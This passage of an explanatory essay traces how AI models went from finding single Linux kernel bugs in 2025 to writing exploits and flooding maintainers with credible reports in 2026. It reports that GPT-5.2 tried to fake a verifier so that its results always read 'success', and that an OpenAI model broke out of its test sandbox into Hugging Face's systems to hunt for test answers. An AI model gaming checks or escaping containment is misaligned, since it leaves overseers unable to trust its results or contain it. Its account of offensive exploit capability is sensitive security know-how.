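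Heelan had spent much of his career on the older methods, so he knew at first hand what they could and couldn't do. His *About Me* page lists a 2008 master's thesis on generating exploits automatically, a bug-finding tool funded by DARPA (the US military's research agency), and doctoral work at Oxford on exploit generation.

### Arguments over the 2025 result

The argument that this was a real advance is based on the kind of bug o3 found, a race between threads, which it diagnosed without running any code. Heelan knew of no earlier public example of a language model finding a bug like this, and said o3 was a leap forward in models' ability to reason about code.

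A commenter named Ryan objected under Heelan's post to the word "reason", arguing that language models only predict which characters follow which and understand nothing about code. Ryan thought it reckless for security people to believe otherwise, because they might come to rely on a model for analysis it can't do. Heelan answered that he had given almost no thought to the philosophical question and cared about whether he could build useful tools with the model. He said readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would make the same claim about a fuzzer or a symbolic execution tool that solved a similar problem. Ryan accepted this but still feared that the industry would hand all its thinking to models.

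The experiment depends only on the narrower claim. o3 described the race correctly, and its description led to two repairs, whether or not one calls the process reasoning.

Ryan also found it unsurprising that the zero-day resembled the Kerberos bug Heelan was using as a test, a point Heelan's reply did not address. The two bugs are closely related, but the prompt did not describe the Kerberos bug, so o3 can't have used it as a model for the zero-day. A better explanation for the resemblance is that Heelan picked ksmbd, asked for use-after-frees, and already knew that ksmbd's session code was fragile. That makes the find weaker evidence of how o3 would do on a program that no expert had looked at first.

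Heelan's expertise also mattered after the model had answered. Retr0id had noted that he was well placed to recognize the true report. Ryan went further and argued that, strictly speaking, Heelan had made the discovery himself while reading o3's false positives. Whether he did depends partly on what "discovery" means, since Heelan didn't know of the bug until he read the report. But a reader who knew less might well have dismissed that report along with the false ones.

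Later models made expertise less important, at least on easier targets. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. A website plugin is probably a much easier target than a race between threads in the kernel, so the case doesn't show that a novice could have handled o3's logoff report.

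Other readers worried about people who can't check a report and send it anyway. In the Hacker News thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter quentinp blamed such people for the spam sent to open-source projects. Another hoped that Heelan's find was legitimate, unlike the reports that kept reaching curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had complained publicly in January 2024 about worthless AI-written reports.

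Heelan had checked his report and sent the maintainers a patch, but his method was cheap, and anyone could copy it without checking their reports. The fear was well founded at the time. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit best known for Let's Encrypt's free website certificates, later wrote that if a project received AI-written vulnerability reports in 2025, most were probably slop.

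### Exploits for QuickJS

Heelan's next published experiment gave the models much of what o3 had lacked, including tools, a way to test their work and time to keep trying. In January 2026, he reported that agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written working exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Another of his agents, also built on Opus 4.5, had found the bug.

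Each agent started with a report of the bug, an input that triggered it, and ordinary programming tools such as a debugger. Heelan explains in *Anamnesis*, his documentation of the experiment, that he gave no advice on writing exploits because he wanted to see what the models could do without it. Across six scenarios, he varied the defenses around the program and what the exploit had to achieve. He generally ran ten agents per model in each scenario and gave each agent 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

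The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits and solved most of the scenarios in under an hour. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan never gave Opus 4.5 the hardest one because he had seen that model struggle with similar tasks. He doubled the token budget for the hardest scenario, and GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he was running in parallel.

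These results don't support a ranking of the two models. GPT-5.2 seemed to have an edge, but Heelan considered ten runs too few to be sure. In three of the harder scenarios, he also stopped as soon as one of a model's agents succeeded, so those results show that a solution was possible but not how often an agent would find one.

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, so success on it did not prove that the models could exploit those. He also noted that the agents got past the defenses by using known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than by discovering a new, general method. They sometimes combined those gaps in ways that were new to him.

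Heelan called the verifier possibly the most important part of an agent. His verifier ran each exploit and checked whether QuickJS then did something it normally could not, such as open a connection to another program. One scenario also needed a judgment about how the exploit worked, so the verifier used Opus 4.5 to read the code. Heelan noticed that in one run, GPT-5.2 tried to bypass this check by installing a fake version of the software that sent the question to Opus, so that the answer would always be "success".

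The German technology outlet heise praised this openness in *AI and Security*, contrasting Heelan's published code, prompts and limitations with reports about AI attacks that readers have to take entirely on trust. It also pointed out that even a mid-sized criminal gang could afford a thousand times the $50 that the hardest exploit cost.

### Tokens instead of hackers

These results led Heelan to a much broader conclusion than in 2025, when he had described a model that helps experts. He argued that people should start planning for a near future in which a state's or group's ability to attack computers is limited by how many tokens it can process over time, rather than by how many hackers it employs. He called this the "industrialisation" of hacking. He admitted that it might not happen, but thought it better to prepare needlessly than to be caught unprepared.

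Heelan set two conditions for a task to become industrialized in this way. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, in an environment where it can try things, and must cover more of the possibilities as it uses more tokens rather than repeating itself. Second, it needs a fast and accurate verifier that also works without human help. Otherwise, using more tokens produces more answers for people to check, as happened in the o3 experiment.

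Exploit writing meets both conditions. In Heelan's experiments, harder scenarios took more tokens, but extra tokens kept producing solutions until his budget ran out. He also cited OpenAI's bug-finding project Aardvark, which found more and better bugs as spending rose. Still, his evidence comes from one bug in one small program. When Pu and colleagues let agents retry known kernel bugs, further attempts soon stopped improving the results.

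Another advantage of exploit writing is that the agent can search offline. It can fail repeatedly on its own copy of the program and attack the real target only when it has an exploit that works. An intruder trying to break into a company's network, move from machine to machine, stay there and copy data out has to do some of the searching inside that network, where a single wrong step could alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thought he had learned less about this kind of work from his experiments.

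For an early warning, Heelan suggested watching site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's live systems running. Like intruders, these engineers can make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the main database. If companies began to sell agents that did this job with general-purpose models, the same models could probably do much of an intruder's work. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

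More direct evidence appeared within the year. An OpenAI model accidentally broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. The incident became public in July 2026. *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* (Willison, 2026) collects accounts of it and several similar incidents. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. These cases show that agents can operate in live networks, but how often they can do so without a fatal mistake is harder to judge, because failed intrusions attract less publicity than successful ones.

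### The call for tests on real targets

Heelan also complained that nobody had a clear idea of what current models could do. Laboratories were testing them on old vulnerabilities, artificial programs and hacking-competition puzzles, which shows little about how well they can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended software. He urged the laboratories and government AI security institutes to test models on real targets and publish the results. Ideally, a laboratory would report how many billion tokens it had used on the Linux kernel and Firefox, and how many exploits it had produced. He wrote that even a result of zero exploits would be useful, as long as the number of tokens was very large.

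Over the following months, laboratories and security companies began to publish similar results. In April, Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Mythos Preview looked for zero-days in real open-source code. The company withheld details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found because they were still unpatched. The following month, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, called the model a "step-change" in exploit writing and said this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing it generally.

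By the autumn, models could exploit much harder targets than QuickJS. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attacks that an unreleased model developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Linux attack lets an attacker run code remotely without any action by the user, which is far more than anyone has demonstrated with the logoff bug.

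Attackers might not need an unreleased model. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), from the news site The Hacker News (not the forum), reports that the security company XBOW used a publicly available model to help combine three Chrome bugs into a working exploit in six days. XBOW employs Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, according to Smashing Security's profile *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*. In 2025 he argued that a model should have to prove its leads against unmodified ksmbd. Heelan's caveat about the simplicity of QuickJS was right in January but out of date by October.

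### What researchers and maintainers said in 2026

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts. In February 2026, some Hacker News readers were dismissing a report that Opus 4.6 had found 500 zero-days in open-source software. Ptacek warned them, "do not bet against LLMs on this", in a comment quoted on Willison's (2026) blog. In a March essay excerpted in Willison's (2026) *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he predicted that within months a large share of important vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and typing "find me zero days".

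Ptacek's reasons overlap with Heelan's. Finding and exploiting a bug is a search problem, a test can show whether an exploit works, and an agent never gets bored. Ptacek adds that a model has already absorbed a huge amount of source code and every documented type of bug before anyone gives it a task. This would help explain how o3 could diagnose the logoff bug from a short briefing.

Mathias Payer, a software security researcher, attributes the change to feedback. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, he recalls that people in 2025 typically gave a chatbot a file and asked for a vulnerability report. This sometimes worked very well but mostly produced claims that nobody could reproduce. Heelan's o3 experiment was a careful version of this method.

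Payer describes a 2026 workflow in which that method is only the first of four stages. One agent reads the code file by file and writes hundreds of rough reports. A second runs the program to see whether an attacker's input can reach each suspicious place, a third tries to trigger the bug, and a fourth tries to build an exploit. A report like o3's would therefore have to pass two practical tests before a maintainer saw it. Payer believes such agents currently give attackers an advantage, though he hopes they will eventually lead to better code.

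ISRG also dates the change to early 2026. It expects most AI-written reports from that year to contain a real bug, although they are still often wrong about how severe the bug is or whether an attacker could exploit it. It doubts that human researchers would now do better than models at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a program. This is a much stronger view than Heelan held in 2025. Its best guess is that well-funded projects could remove up to 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, while projects without the money or the will to use models would become very easy to attack.

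Some specialists who used these models still saw a role for themselves. In September 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm that spread between phones through WeChat calls. With AI's help, its team found the bug and wrote the first exploit in about two days. In a statement that Willison quotes, Calif said that AI could already do most of the work, while its people had judged what to target and how to test it safely. Heelan had predicted a similar role for experts, though by then their share of the work had shrunk.

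Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of the HAProxy networking software, described how reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list had changed in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase was entirely AI slop. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and its members had to recruit more maintainers to handle them. Different people had also begun to report the same bug, which had never happened before and now happened daily. According to *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood*, curl's Stenberg described the same shift at about the same time.

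One true report from that spring concerned Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel bug that the security company Theori found with its AI tool Xint Code. The bug came from a 2017 change and let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Unlike the logoff bug, it was not remote, since an attacker needed an account on the machine, but Theori had a working exploit. Theori told the kernel's developers, who fixed the bug. At the end of April, Theori published the exploit, before the major distributions had sent the fix to their users.

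Several security specialists criticized Theori for not warning the distributions. Theori's chief executive replied that the old way of coordinating such announcements could not keep up with the number of bugs AI was finding. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had circulated the ksmbd patches, said that nothing distinguished Copy Fail from the bugs kernel developers fix every week except its website and simple demonstration.

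The surge in bug reports might be temporary. Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, in which case the maintainers were working through an old backlog. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reply to Tarreau on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) added that this would last only if new code was given the same AI review before it entered the kernel.

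Security reports continued to burden other projects later in the year. The file-copying program rclone had received about 20 in its first ten years, and its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, counted more than 40 in one month in the summer of 2026. About three quarters of those contained something that needed attention. The database PostgreSQL released its yearly update in November, two months late. Willison attributes the delay mainly to the number of AI-reported issues its developers had to fix first.
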